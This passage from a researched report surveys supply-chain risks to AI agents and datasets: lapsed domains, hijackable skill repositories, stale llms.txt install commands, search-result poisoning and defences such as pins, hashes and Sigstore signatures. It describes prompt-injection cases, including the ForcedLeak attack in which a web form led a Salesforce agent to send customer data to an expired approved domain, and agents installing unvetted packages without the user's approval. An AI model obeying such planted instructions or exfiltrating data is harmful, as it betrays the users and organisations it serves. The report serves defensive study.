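The harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports the security company Forcepoint's view that an AI that can only summarise pages is low-risk, while one that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a valuable target. If the birdwatching assistant can only talk to its user, a hostile forecast server can spoil an outing or recommend a scam website. If the team also lets the assistant read the user's email to find trip dates, an instruction in the forecast might make it forward private messages.

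Google scanned several versions of the Common Crawl archive and found that malicious injections in web pages rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggested that attackers were sharing tools. The 32% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how many injections there were, and these scans looked for hostile text on any page, whether or not the domain had changed hands.

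### Retired tool servers

Suppose the company behind the forecast server closes and stops paying for its domain. The assistant's calls fail until a stranger registers the domain and sets up a server at the same address. The stranger can then change the tools or their descriptions, as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows, and may also receive any access key the client sends with its requests.

The outage should warn the team, as it does when a model disappears from a hub, but an agent can hide it from users. A conventional program usually stops with an error message when it cannot reach a server. An agent may find the forecast somewhere else and carry on, so nobody complains and the dead address stays in the configuration.

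The number of such addresses is growing. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI models around the site, and Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* found that 44.9% of these files advertised an address where agents could contact a service. The analysis's totals imply about 584,000 files, so more than 260,000 did so. Some of these addresses may be duplicates or may never have worked, and the others keep working only as long as somebody renews a domain or keeps an account.

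The large campaigns that researchers described in 2026 did not need a retired address. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by the security vendor Island, reports about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub, more than 800 of which posed as agent skills or MCP servers. These fakes appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. The whole operation had more than 14 million downloads, but that figure includes repositories unrelated to AI.

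Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of malicious skills that made agents run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The skills had passed 1.7 million installs on the marketplace Skills.sh by August 2, 2026, but Zenity warns that the marketplace's counter does not count unique users.

Unlike these fakes, a retired server's address would come with users who have already connected the server to their agents and decided what it may do.

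### Skills that stay in their authors' repositories

A skill usually consists of a SKILL.md file, in which the author explains in ordinary language what the skill does and when to use it, and any scripts the skill needs. Once a skill is installed, the agent works from the copy on the user's computer, so a takeover of the skill's source affects new installations and updates, much as it would for a package.

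For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. On GitHub and two of the marketplaces, between 12% and 16% of the skills contained at least one script, compared with 44% on the third marketplace, ClawHub. A skill without scripts can still do harm, because the agent may follow its written instructions.

The marketplaces differ in what they store. ClawHub keeps its own copy of each skill and sends that copy to users. Skills.sh is an index of skills in other people's GitHub repositories, and its installer fetches them from GitHub. Authors don't have to submit anything or prove who they are. A skill enters the index when somebody installs it using the Skills.sh installer with usage reporting on. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions and offers downloads on its website, but its installer also fetches skills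 from GitHub.

When an author changes their GitHub account name, skill index entries that point to the old name can be hijacked. As with a renamed Hugging Face account, a redirect keeps the old entry working until a stranger claims the old name and recreates the repository. Anyone who then installs the skill from the index gets the stranger's version. GitHub blocks the reuse of a repository name only after the repository reaches a certain number of downloads, and most skills are too new or obscure to reach that threshold.

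This can't happen in the same way to a skill on ClawHub, because ClawHub keeps its own copy. If the author renames or deletes their GitHub account, a stranger who claims the old name cannot change that copy. However, the author's later corrections reach users only when somebody publishes them to the marketplace.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested which skills a stranger could take over. They registered the abandoned account names they found and checked whether GitHub would let them recreate the repositories. They didn't create any, because that would have broken redirects that people still used. They have kept the account names so that nobody else can claim them.

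The indexes listed 121 skills that led to seven repositories open to takeover. Skills.sh listed 77 of these skills, in five repositories, and SkillsDirectory listed the other 44, in two. The most popular repository had 159 GitHub stars. On Skills.sh, which publishes download counts, the exposed skills had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032.

These 121 skills are about one in 2,000 of all those the researchers collected. The true number is probably higher, because the team had to register each account by hand and so left out repositories with fewer than five stars, though the skills they missed presumably had few users. The downloads also overstate the number of people at risk, for the reason Zenity gives. The study shows that a takeover was possible but doesn't describe any attacker carrying one out.

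References in these indexes go out of date quickly. The researchers tried to fetch every skill the marketplaces listed and found that 21,800 were no longer in the listed repositories. They also found that 188 repositories had become private or required a login. Most of these dead entries are probably harmless because the repository's owner still has the account, but they accumulated in a very young market, and the study's chart of weekly activity starts only in November 2025.

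Hosting copies leaves other risks. Publishers log in to ClawHub with their GitHub accounts, so anyone who takes over one of these accounts might be able to publish a malicious update. The researchers also found that ClawHub's API revealed the email address behind each publisher's GitHub account, which neither GitHub profiles nor ClawHub's pages normally show. The attacker who took over the Python package ctx got in through the lapsed domain of the email address behind its publisher's account.

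Security scanners are unlikely to catch a change of owner. Marketplaces scan skills for dangerous content, but the scanners disagree about what is dangerous. When five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh, at least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33. Holzbauer and colleagues checked 2,887 cases flagged by two scanners against the GitHub project around each skill, and only 15 still looked suspicious. Users who see this many false alarms will probably learn to ignore them. A clean result also applies only to the files as they were on the day of the scan.

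### Links inside skills

In June 2026, AIR Security tested what could happen after such a scan by publishing a skill that linked to an outside page. The scanners passed the skill. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* explains that they checked only the submitted package, so AIR could rewrite the linked page afterwards. AIR reported that the skill reached 26,000 agents. Nobody has independently confirmed that number, though other researchers have shown that the scanners don't check linked pages.

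AIR controlled the page throughout, so no name changed owners. But the same blind spot would help someone who re-registered a domain that a legitimate skill linked to, because the skill's files and scan result would stay the same. A marketplace that hosts copies of skills is no safer here. ClawHub's copy, for example, preserves the link but not the linked page.

Some skills link to domains that their authors never controlled. Writers of instructions often need a made-up address as an example. The safe choice is example.com, which the internet's naming authorities reserve so that nobody can register it. Other addresses that look invented may already be real domains, or somebody may register them later.

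Manifold Security, another company with a commercial interest in the subject, found such placeholder domains in 349 agent skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the domains were sending visitors to scams, which Manifold observed on macOS. The operators "cloaked" the redirects, showing them to some visitors and hiding them from others.

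The scams were live, so the weakness is more than theoretical. The counts are weaker evidence of danger. A person who reads setup instructions knows to replace a placeholder with a real address, and many of the 359,000 files may be tests or comments that never cause a request. An agent might open the address as written, but a redirect designed to fool someone at a Mac may have no effect on software that only reads the text. If nobody trustworthy ever owned a placeholder, the danger comes from the author's careless choice of example rather than from an earlier owner's reputation.

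Such mistakes spread because people copy skills from one another. *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands*, from the software security vendor Aikido, traces a package name that an AI model made up, much as the models in Unit 42's tests invented domains. The name passed from skill to skill, although no major project adopted it. People treated the skills as documentation and reviewed them less carefully than they would have reviewed code. An Aikido researcher claimed the name and published a harmless placeholder under it, and nobody was hurt.

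### Setup instructions written for agents

The llms.txt files that advertise services to agents can also contain outdated instructions. Common Crawl describes such a file as a small map of a website, with a title, a summary and a list of important pages. The file neither grants nor blocks access, and crawlers don't have to read it. Software companies also put installation instructions in these files so that an agent can set up a product without reading the full documentation.

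In August 2026, Pandex, an Israeli startup then still in stealth, reported how many of these instructions led to names that anyone could claim. The researchers began with about 15,000 companies and found files on 6,214 working domains (三村, 2026, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*). Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, says these domains belonged to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of the sites (about 2%), a file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered.

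News reports give two totals for the files, 8,565 and 8,265, probably because of a typo. They also mention 237 claimable names, which would be about two per affected site. The names included packages from six registries, expired domains, and abandoned addresses on web-hosting services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*.

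The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages under them. Each package contacted the researchers' server when it ran. The first call came within four minutes, from what the researchers identified as a Fortune 500 company, and a call from a second such company followed within the hour. Schneier reports a few dozen later calls from startups and other Fortune 500 companies. The researchers collected no data from the companies and did not try to get further into their networks. They have not named the companies, which were still fixing the problem.

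There is good evidence that coding agents caused at least some of the installations. The packages recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Automatic mirrors produced most of the extra downloads in the ctx attack, but they can't explain the calls here, because a mirror only copies a package and these packages had to run before they could call. Security firms routinely run new packages to look for malware, so a call within four minutes could have come from one of them rather than from a customer's agent. The evidence also doesn't show how often agents install such packages, since nobody knows how many read the same instructions and installed nothing.

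Pandex also ran its own tests with five configurations of leading models and two command-line agents. 三村 reports that in some cases the agent needed only the name of the software company. It found the instruction in the official documentation on its own and installed the unregistered package. The user had never seen the package's name or approved it.

Many of the 237 names probably never had an owner. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists as causes human error, copying mistakes, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation made up by an AI model. Tom's Hardware adds packages that did not exist yet. Only the abandoned names and expired domains involve trust earned by a previous owner, so at most 237 of the links are stale, and the true number may be far lower.

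Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, emphasises abandoned names. In remarks quoted by a reader of Schneier's post, Hertz contrasts them with prompt injection, where someone plants a malicious instruction. A company's instruction to install a package can be honest and correct when the company writes it, and become dangerous only when a stranger claims the package's name.

The one real attack that Pandex found used a name of the other sort. Clerk, which provides login systems for websites, had published documentation for agents that included a command to run one of its tools. The tool was part of a larger package, and nobody had registered a package under the tool's own name on the JavaScript registry npm. When npm's program for running tools does not find a tool on the computer, it can download a package of that name from the registry. Somebody then registered the name and published code that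 sent information about the computer to an outside server.

OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, is dated July 24, more than a month before Pandex's study became public. It classifies the package as a "typosquat", which normally means a misspelling of a real name. But 三村 points out that Clerk's official documentation led to this name. A developer who checked the spelling against Clerk's instructions would have found an exact match. Clerk has since changed its documentation to specify the package that contains the tool.

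As with PyTorch's torchtriton, the company had not reserved the name in the public registry, so there was no earlier owner to monitor.

It is unclear how many agents read llms.txt files. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* examined server logs and found that 28% of the sites had such a file. Common Crawl reports that Semrush, which like Ahrefs sells search-ranking tools, watched one site for two months and saw no visits to the file from four well-known AI crawlers.

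Given these results, a stale instruction on an average website is unlikely to do any harm. They are weaker evidence about the documentation of popular programming tools, which coding agents have a reason to look up. The crawlers that Semrush watched for mostly collect pages for training or search, while an agent may use a different program to fetch a page during a task. Pandex needed only a few files that agents read, and it got its first call within minutes.

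Domain traders now use llms.txt files to promote domains to AI agents. Common Crawl found that 2.54% of the llms.txt files in its collection, or roughly 15,000, did this on parked domains, which have an owner but no real website. An offer to sell a domain is not an attack. But some of these domains probably once had real websites, so an agent that follows an old link to one may now find text that a speculator wrote for it.

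### Lapsed websites in search results

An agent can also reach a lapsed domain that no documentation mentions, because a search engine may still return the site. AIR Security calls this "Web Hole". *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AIR's researchers wrote about 2,000 queries that an agent might make and checked the roughly 6,500 sites in the results. The domains of 36 sites were unregistered and available to buy.

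The sites had earned their search rankings while they had real owners. A search engine's index doesn't always reflect that a site has gone, so someone who buys the domain may inherit its ranking. Every agent that uses the search engine then relies on this residual trust. AIR also considered a slower method, in which an attacker builds a useful site, waits for it to rise in the rankings and then changes the content. This requires no lapsed domain or change of owner.

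A page found this way may change before it reaches the agent. Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит*, describes the process for Claude. One tool returns a list of results, another downloads the page the agent selects, and a language model summarises the page before the agent uses it. The summary might omit a hostile instruction or present it as helpful advice. The user doesn't see the page, and often doesn't see the summary either. Someone who checks the page in a browser may get a different version, since AIR found sites that showed agents and people different content.

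As Antipov notes, AIR presents no evidence of mass break-ins through these domains. The 36 sites were empty when the researchers found them, so an agent that opened one would have received an error. AIR also chose the queries, and its count doesn't show how high the sites ranked or how often an agent would have picked them over a working site. A search engine may drop a dead site on its next visit, which would leave a buyer little time. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a stranger could have gotten a page into some agents' search results by buying a domain.

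In a larger study published on November 23, 2026, AIR sent 4,719 coding questions to eight search services that supply agents with results, and checked more than 282,000 results. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every service at least once returned content already known to be malicious. This happened in 534 searches, or about 1.4% of the total if every question went to every service. The rate for individual services ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%.

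These figures show that agents already encounter hostile pages during ordinary programming work, and that an attacker can get into search results without buying a lapsed domain. They cover malicious content of every origin, so they don't show how much came from domains with new owners. After Web Hole, AIR advised checking web content before it reaches an agent. This is sensible, but a company in AIR's business could be expected to recommend it.

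### Expired entries on permission lists

Many organisations try to limit the damage from hostile text by letting an agent contact only the outside domain names on an approved list. The list should block a request to send private data to an unknown server. But an entry stays on the list when its domain lapses, so the domain's next owner gets the permission. This is a stale link in the strict sense, because somebody formally granted the permission.

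Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated the problem in September 2025 with an attack it called ForcedLeak. It targeted Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Noma put instructions into a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent also read the instructions, then collected information about other customers and tried to send it to an outside address.

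Salesforce's security policy should have blocked the transfer, because it allowed connections only to approved domains. One of the approved domains had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5. The policy still allowed connections to that domain, so the data could be sent there.

Unlike in Web Hole, the agent here read nothing from the lapsed domain. The hostile text came in through the form, and the domain only received the stolen data, so a filter that inspected incoming web pages would not have helped. Noma needed the form to make the agent send any data, and without the domain it would have had to find another way to get the data out.

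Salesforce regained control of the domain and, in September 2025, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. This new control is also a list of names, so it will keep working only if someone removes entries whose domains lapse.

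## Pins and content hashes

In ForcedLeak, the permission list contained only a domain name, so the entry stayed valid when Noma bought the domain. A pipeline can avoid this problem by storing something more specific, either a pin, which requests one fixed version, or a content hash, which identifies the exact bytes that should arrive. People often confuse the two, partly because many pins are hashes.

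A pin is the part of a request that specifies which version to send. If the birdwatching team asks Hugging Face for one saved state of its image model, the team relies on the platform to send the right files. A content hash lets the team check the files itself. Its computer calculates the hash of the files it receives and compares it with one that somebody recorded earlier. The team can then reject wrong files, whoever sent them.

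With a pin or a content hash, the pipeline no longer accepts whatever the name returns, so the first premise of the takeover argument is false. A pin achieves this only if someone other than the name's owner stores the versions. A stranger who takes over an account on Hugging Face or PyPI doesn't control the platform, but one who buys a domain controls the server behind it. The next owner of example.org could put any picture at images.example.org/v3/heron.jpg, even though the "v3" makes the address look pinned. Pins can therefore protect models and packages, but pictures listed by address need hashes.

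### Tags and commits

Hugging Face and GitHub store projects with Git, a program that records a folder's history as a series of saved states called *commits*. Git identifies each commit by a hash that depends on its files, its date and message, and the commits before it, so changing any of these changes the identifier.

The identifiers are long strings of digits and letters, so Git also supports readable labels. A *branch* such as "main" normally points to the newest commit. A *tag* such as "v1.0" usually marks a release, and many developers expect it to stay on the same commit. But the repository's owner can delete a tag or move it to another commit. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that anyone who uses a movable label trusts the owner on every future run, because the code behind the label can change even if the user's project doesn't.

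Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, measured how often tags change. They compared successive copies of the same projects, saved from 2016 to 2025 by Software Heritage, an archive of public code repositories. They found about 10.2 million alterations in 188,713 repositories, or 0.41% of the repositories with at least one tag and two saved copies. Most were deletions. In 626,008 cases the tag had moved, and in 68% of those it led to different files. The true numbers are probably higher, because the archive misses a tag that moves and moves back between two saves.

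Most of these owners were probably correcting a release or tidying up. But in 2025 an attacker moved the tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made step for automated builds on GitHub, so that builds using the old release names ran malicious code. The repository had not changed owners. A stranger who re-registers a deleted account can create a new repository with its own "v1.0" tag, and a program that requests "v1.0" would then get the stranger's files without an error.

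A full commit hash is safer. Suppose the team pinned OldLab/birds to one, and a stranger has since registered OldLab and uploaded another model. The new repository has a different history, so it does not contain the requested commit and the download should fail. This is an inference from how Git works, as nobody seems to have published a test of this case. Unit 42 recommends this kind of pin, which a developer sets with the "revision" option.

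The stranger could prevent the error by uploading a saved copy of OldLab's original history. The pinned commit would then exist again with its original files, so the team would get the genuine model. To put different files behind the same identifier, the stranger would have to create contents that produce an existing hash, which no one can practically do. SHA-1, Git's traditional hash function, has known weaknesses, but exploiting them requires preparing both versions in advance, so they don't help the stranger match a commit that already exists.

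*Git Hash Chain Malleability* (2026) describes a way to alter the most recent signed commit so that its hash changes but its files stay the same and its signature stays valid. Pins are unaffected because they still identify the original commit, but a platform that bans a malicious commit by its hash would not recognise the same files under the new one.

A failed download protects the team only if somebody investigates it. A developer in a hurry might delete the pinned revision to get the program working again, and the next request would return the stranger's model.

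### What a pin leaves out

A pin applies to one request, but loading a model may involve several. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, found custom Python code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories. They ran several scanners on the code that could run while a model loads, and one of them, Bandit, gave 3,803 warnings of unsafe downloads from the hub. One repository can produce several warnings, so this figure does not give the share of models affected. A pin on a model fixes the text of this code, but if the code requests another file by name alone, it gets whatever that name returns at the time.

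A model's configuration can also make the loader fetch code from a second repository. The Transformers library, Hugging Face's main tool for loading models, has a separate setting for the version of that code. If a developer pins only the model, the code can still change.

Some dependencies are harder to see because they are inside a library. Pinning a Stable Diffusion model, for example, would not have covered the Diffusers library's own lookup in Runway's repository. Unit 42 advises teams to search their code for every model reference, including those in default values and comments, but that search would also have missed the library's lookup.

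Some developers also misunderstand what a pin does. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 online discussions about running code from model repositories. Some developers confused the revision setting with trust_remote_code, the setting that allows such code to run, and believed that using one took care of the other. If a developer enables trust_remote_code without setting a revision, the program will run the newest code from whoever owns the name.

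Pins can also keep a team on software with known flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two libraries that offered supposedly safe ways to load complete models. Each flaw let a model file run code of an attacker's choosing. Keras fixed one in version 3.9 and another in version 3.11.3, so a team still pinned to version 3.8 would have both. No one appears to have measured how often pins delay security fixes in AI projects.

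Software projects tend to keep their references to models for a long time. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. Developers had added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases (about 14%), a third of the rate for ordinary software libraries. They also tended to add new models without removing old ones. A team therefore has few pins to update, but an unpinned name may stay in the project for years, and its owner can change in that time.

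### How many projects use pins

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) provides the most direct count for models. Of the 401 open-source applications it studied, each with at least 100 GitHub stars, only 47 (12%) specified a version for any model. The study counted tags as well as commit hashes, so the share with a fixed commit was probably lower. It examined the code as it stood in February 2024, before Unit 42 published its takeovers, and practice may have improved since then.

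*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure that looks better. An automatic detector flagged 72 of 200 open-source systems that use language models, or 36%, for requesting a model without a fixed version. A manual check of 23 warnings found one mistake. The paper does not estimate how many cases the detector missed, so the other 64% cannot all be assumed to pin their models. Many of these systems also use a different kind of model, one that runs on a company's own servers. A name such as "gpt-4o" can lead to a newer version after an update, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one dated release. Users never receive the model's files, so they have nothing to hash and must rely on the company to keep the dated name pointing to the same release.

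Fixed commits are also rare in the automated builds that test and publish software. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 build files. Only 6.3% identified at least one ready-made step by its commit hash, and the share was 2.7% for Python projects. In contrast, 93.7% identified at least one step by a tag, the kind of label that the attacker moved in tj-actions/changed-files.

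All three studies looked at public code, and companies may be more careful with their private systems. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, which suggests that pinning is more common for packages than for models. This is probably because many package tools can pin versions automatically by writing a *lockfile*, a list of the exact version of every package in a project, including the packages that other packages need. A lockfile often also contains a hash of each file, which the installer checks on later installs.

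Models have no equivalent, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), because developers have no standard way to tie a model's name to a verified hash. Often they don't even have a list of the models they use. In 59% of the applications studied in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, the models' names appeared only in the source code, so anyone checking them would first have to search the code.

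Nguyen and colleagues also looked for checks that developers had written themselves. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as vulnerable, and analysed 1,156 Python files that used some of them. In the recurring code patterns around the models' names, they found no hash comparisons and no checks of a model's origin. Some programs tested a condition before loading a model, but only to choose between models or to see whether a copy was already on disk. The method picks out the most frequent patterns, so it could have missed occasional checks. The files also all used flagged models, so their developers may have been less careful than most.

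### Comparing pictures with recorded hashes

For a list of pictures, the procedure is simple. When the dataset's makers fetch picture x from its address, they calculate h = H(x), where H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, and publish h beside the address and caption. Later, a user fetches whatever is at that address, x′, and keeps it only if

H(x′) = h

Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The user's program has to compare the hashes before it resizes the picture, because resizing changes the bytes. With this check in place, an attacker who buys a lapsed domain cannot get a different picture into the training set and can only cause the program to reject the entry.

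The check also rejects many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues measured how many by comparing a 2018 copy of CC3M with a new download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the same hash. A user who applied the check strictly would therefore lose 1.8 million of the available pictures, or 62%. Websites often recompress pictures, crop them or replace them with larger versions, and each of these changes the hash.

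In the researchers' 2022 survey, 1.04% of CC3M's pictures, or roughly 34,000, were on expired domains. Strict checking would thus discard about 50 live pictures for each one on an expired domain. The 34,000 pictures were on domains that did not exist in 2022, while the 1.8 million were online in 2023 in a changed form. A picture could belong to both groups if somebody bought its domain between the two measurements and put up a new file. But even if that had happened to all 34,000, they would make up only about 2% of the changed pictures. The survey also missed domains that strangers had bought before 2022, so the real share could be somewhat higher.

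A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that anyone has attacked a picture. Discarding mismatched pictures matters less when a team needs only a small share of the dataset. If the birdwatching team wants a few million pictures from LAION-5B's list of billions, it can lose more than half of the candidates and still have enough. Someone repeating an earlier experiment on CC3M would have only a third of the original data, which might not be representative, since websites that never change their old files may differ from those that do.

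### Hashes based on appearance

A *perceptual hash* depends on what a picture looks like rather than its exact bytes. Similar pictures get the same or similar values, so a program can accept a file whose value is close enough to the recorded one. This would keep many of the 1.8 million pictures that strict checking discards from CC3M. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes for this purpose.

Perceptual hashes detect changes that nobody has tried to hide. For example, they would probably have caught the speculator's advertisements in CC3M, because the advertisements looked nothing like the original pictures.

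An attacker can get around a perceptual hash check because many different files share the same hash value by design, and the attacker can read the recorded value in the dataset's own list. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research in which people altered pictures to fool such functions, and they expect that an attacker could do the same with a poisoned picture. They conclude that perceptual hashes would preserve more of a dataset but would not meaningfully prevent this kind of poisoning. They do not settle whether some other check could tolerate ordinary edits and still stop an attacker.

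### Which datasets have hashes

Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of all ten datasets in their main survey and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes. They also looked at three datasets that came out after the first version of their paper.

| Dataset | Before the suggestion | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | Hashes of the pictures, from version 1.2 | No change needed |
| FaceScrub | Hashes of the pictures | No change needed |
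| CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M | None | SHA-256 hashes of the pictures |
| The three parts of LAION-5B | Hashes of the address and caption only | SHA-256 hashes of the pictures |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes | No change reported |
| VGG Face | None | No change reported |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | Not yet published | None at release |

Six datasets gained hashes, so eight of the original ten now have them. The early LAION-5B hashes could not protect the pictures, because LAION had calculated them from the text of each web address and caption. Those hashes would still match if someone bought a domain on the list and replaced every picture on it.

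FaceScrub and PubFig had the right kind of hash for years, but few people used it. Neither dataset came with an official download program, so users relied on third-party scripts. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script checked them by default, but the PubFig script required users to run a separate program afterwards.

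Larger datasets have an advantage here because most people download them with the same program. Carlini and colleagues added the optional hash check to img2dataset. Other tools also leave such checks off by default. Nguyen and colleagues note, for example, that Hugging Face's Datasets library verifies the checksums of downloaded files only if the user asks.

The three datasets from 2023 had no hashes, although the problem was public by then. DataComp CommonPool, by contrast, lists a SHA-256 hash for each picture. Croissant, a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets, has a field for the SHA-256 hash of each file in a dataset. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, however, that file is the list, so the hash can be used to check that the list is intact but not that the pictures are, much like LAION-5B's early hashes.

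### What a matching hash cannot show

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but the original may have been dangerous. One model that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appears in 449 GitHub repositories even though the security database lists it as able to run code when it loads. If all 449 projects had pinned the model and checked its hash, the checks would have passed and the projects would have loaded the flagged file.

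Some developers rely on a file's format to make it safe. In their study of Keras and Skops, Digregorio and colleagues found this unreliable too. Both libraries store a model's structure as JSON, a plain-text data format, so users could reasonably assume that such a file contains nothing to run, but the researchers' test files ran code. Recording the hash of such a file on the first day would have protected it from any later change.

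The recorded hash also has to come from a trustworthy first copy. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M pictures from 2018, so their hashes match what the dataset's makers saw. Nobody had saved the original files for LAION-400M, so its hashes probably come from a later download. If a domain had changed owners before that download, a check against those hashes would accept the new owner's pictures and reject the genuine ones. The researchers searched LAION-400M in 2022 and found no sign of an attack, which makes this less worrying in practice.

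Lockfiles have the same weakness. When a developer first adds a package, the package tool records the hash of whatever it receives. Someone who added ctx to a project during the ten days after its takeover could have locked in the malicious version, which would then have passed the hash check on every later installation.

Finally, the user has to get the right list of hashes. Carlini and colleagues' defence assumes that the dataset's makers are honest and that everyone receives the same list. An intruder who could edit the list could replace a picture's hash along with its address. A signature on the list would show who had published it. For datasets where they had original or nearly original files, the researchers also stored their own copies of the hashes separately, so that users could compare the two lists. As a longer-term measure, they suggest a public log of all addresses, captions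 and hashes, modelled on the logs that record website certificates. The log would help people notice if a dataset's makers gave one user a different list from everyone else.

### Private copies

A hash lets a tool detect that a file has changed but doesn't help it recover the original. Build instructions for Nix, a package manager for Linux and other systems, can name a tag and give the expected hash of the source code. Rapaport and colleagues found 32 Nix packages whose instructions relied on tags that somebody had altered, and they confirmed build errors in seven. Nix rejected the altered code, which was the safe result, but then only someone with another copy of the original could build the packages. Nix keeps such copies in a central store, so many users would never have noticed the problem.

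A team can also keep its own copies of models, which Unit 42 recommends for sensitive systems. The team scans the model's repository thoroughly, copies it to storage it controls, and has its programs load the model from there. Because the programs no longer use the public name, they are unaffected if it changes owners or stops working. The scan is the weak step because it can miss malicious files. Digregorio and colleagues got files that exploited the Keras and Skops flaws past Hugging Face's built-in scanners.

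Keeping a copy of a single model is usually easy. The birdwatching team's image model would probably fit on an ordinary disk, and projects change their models so rarely that someone could review each new version. But storing all 240 terabytes of LAION-5B's pictures is beyond most small teams.

The makers of a dataset could solve the problem for everyone by publishing the pictures themselves. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence and cite YFCC100M, a large collection of photographs and videos, as a dataset that did this. They consider it unrealistic for most of the datasets they studied, for the same reasons that the makers published lists of URLs.

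A private copy also keeps material that others have tried to remove. If a website takes down a photograph at the request of the person in it, the photograph is missing from later downloads but remains in copies that teams have already made. A team that stores its own pictures has to handle such requests itself.

Some companies use a mirror that fetches a package or model from its public source the first time an employee requests it, and keeps a copy. This protects employees who request the same version later. But if a stranger already owns the public name when the first request is made, the mirror will store the stranger's file and give it to everyone who asks afterwards.

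## Signatures and provenance records

A team can mirror a stranger's file without noticing if it has no earlier copy to compare it with. Every new version of a model or package raises the same problem, since nobody can record a file's hash before the file exists. A signature works in both cases because it ties the file to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

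Suppose OldLab signed every version of its bird model and the birdwatching team has OldLab's public key. A stranger who registers the deleted OldLab account can upload a different model but can't sign it with OldLab's key, so the team's program rejects it. If OldLab releases a better model, the program accepts the update without anyone recording a new hash first.

The program must also reject unsigned files, or the stranger could leave the signature out. Few public models are signed at present, so a team that applied this rule to every download would have few models to choose from.

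### Signing and checking one model

IBM signs some of its Granite language models, though IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. IBM uses Sigstore, an open-source project that issues certificates to people who sign software and keeps a public log of their signatures. A publisher using Sigstore needs each key for only a few minutes, whereas older methods required guarding one secret key for years. Google (2025) notes that the average developer would not want to manage long-lived keys and replace them after a theft.

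Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe how a publisher signs a model this way:

1. The publisher logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, Microsoft or a company's own login service. The provider issues an identity token, a short signed statement of who has logged in.
2. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys, one secret and one public.
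3. The software sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the key to the publisher's identity, which may be an email address. The certificate typically expires after 10 minutes.
4. The software hashes the model's files and signs the result with the secret key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, Rekor, which returns proof that it has recorded them. The publisher no longer needs the secret key.
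6. The publisher uploads the model together with a small file that contains the signature, the certificate and the proof.

To check the model, a user runs a command that gives the expected identity and the provider that should have confirmed it. For IBM's models, these are the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and a login service at ibm.com. The tool hashes the downloaded files again and checks them against the signature, the certificate and the proof. The certificate has usually expired by then, but the log entry shows that the publisher signed while it was valid. The check fails if a file has changed since signing.

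Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the hashing and signing of models on a powerful server. The 30-gigabyte version of the language model Llama 3.1 took about 1.5 seconds. The largest version, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. Checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time. An ordinary computer would be slower, but the time it takes isn't a good reason for a small team to skip the check.

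The user also has to learn the signer's correct identity from a source that a stranger doesn't control. If the user copies the identity from the model's page after a takeover, it may be the stranger's, and the stranger's model will then pass verification.

### When the signer's identity changes owners

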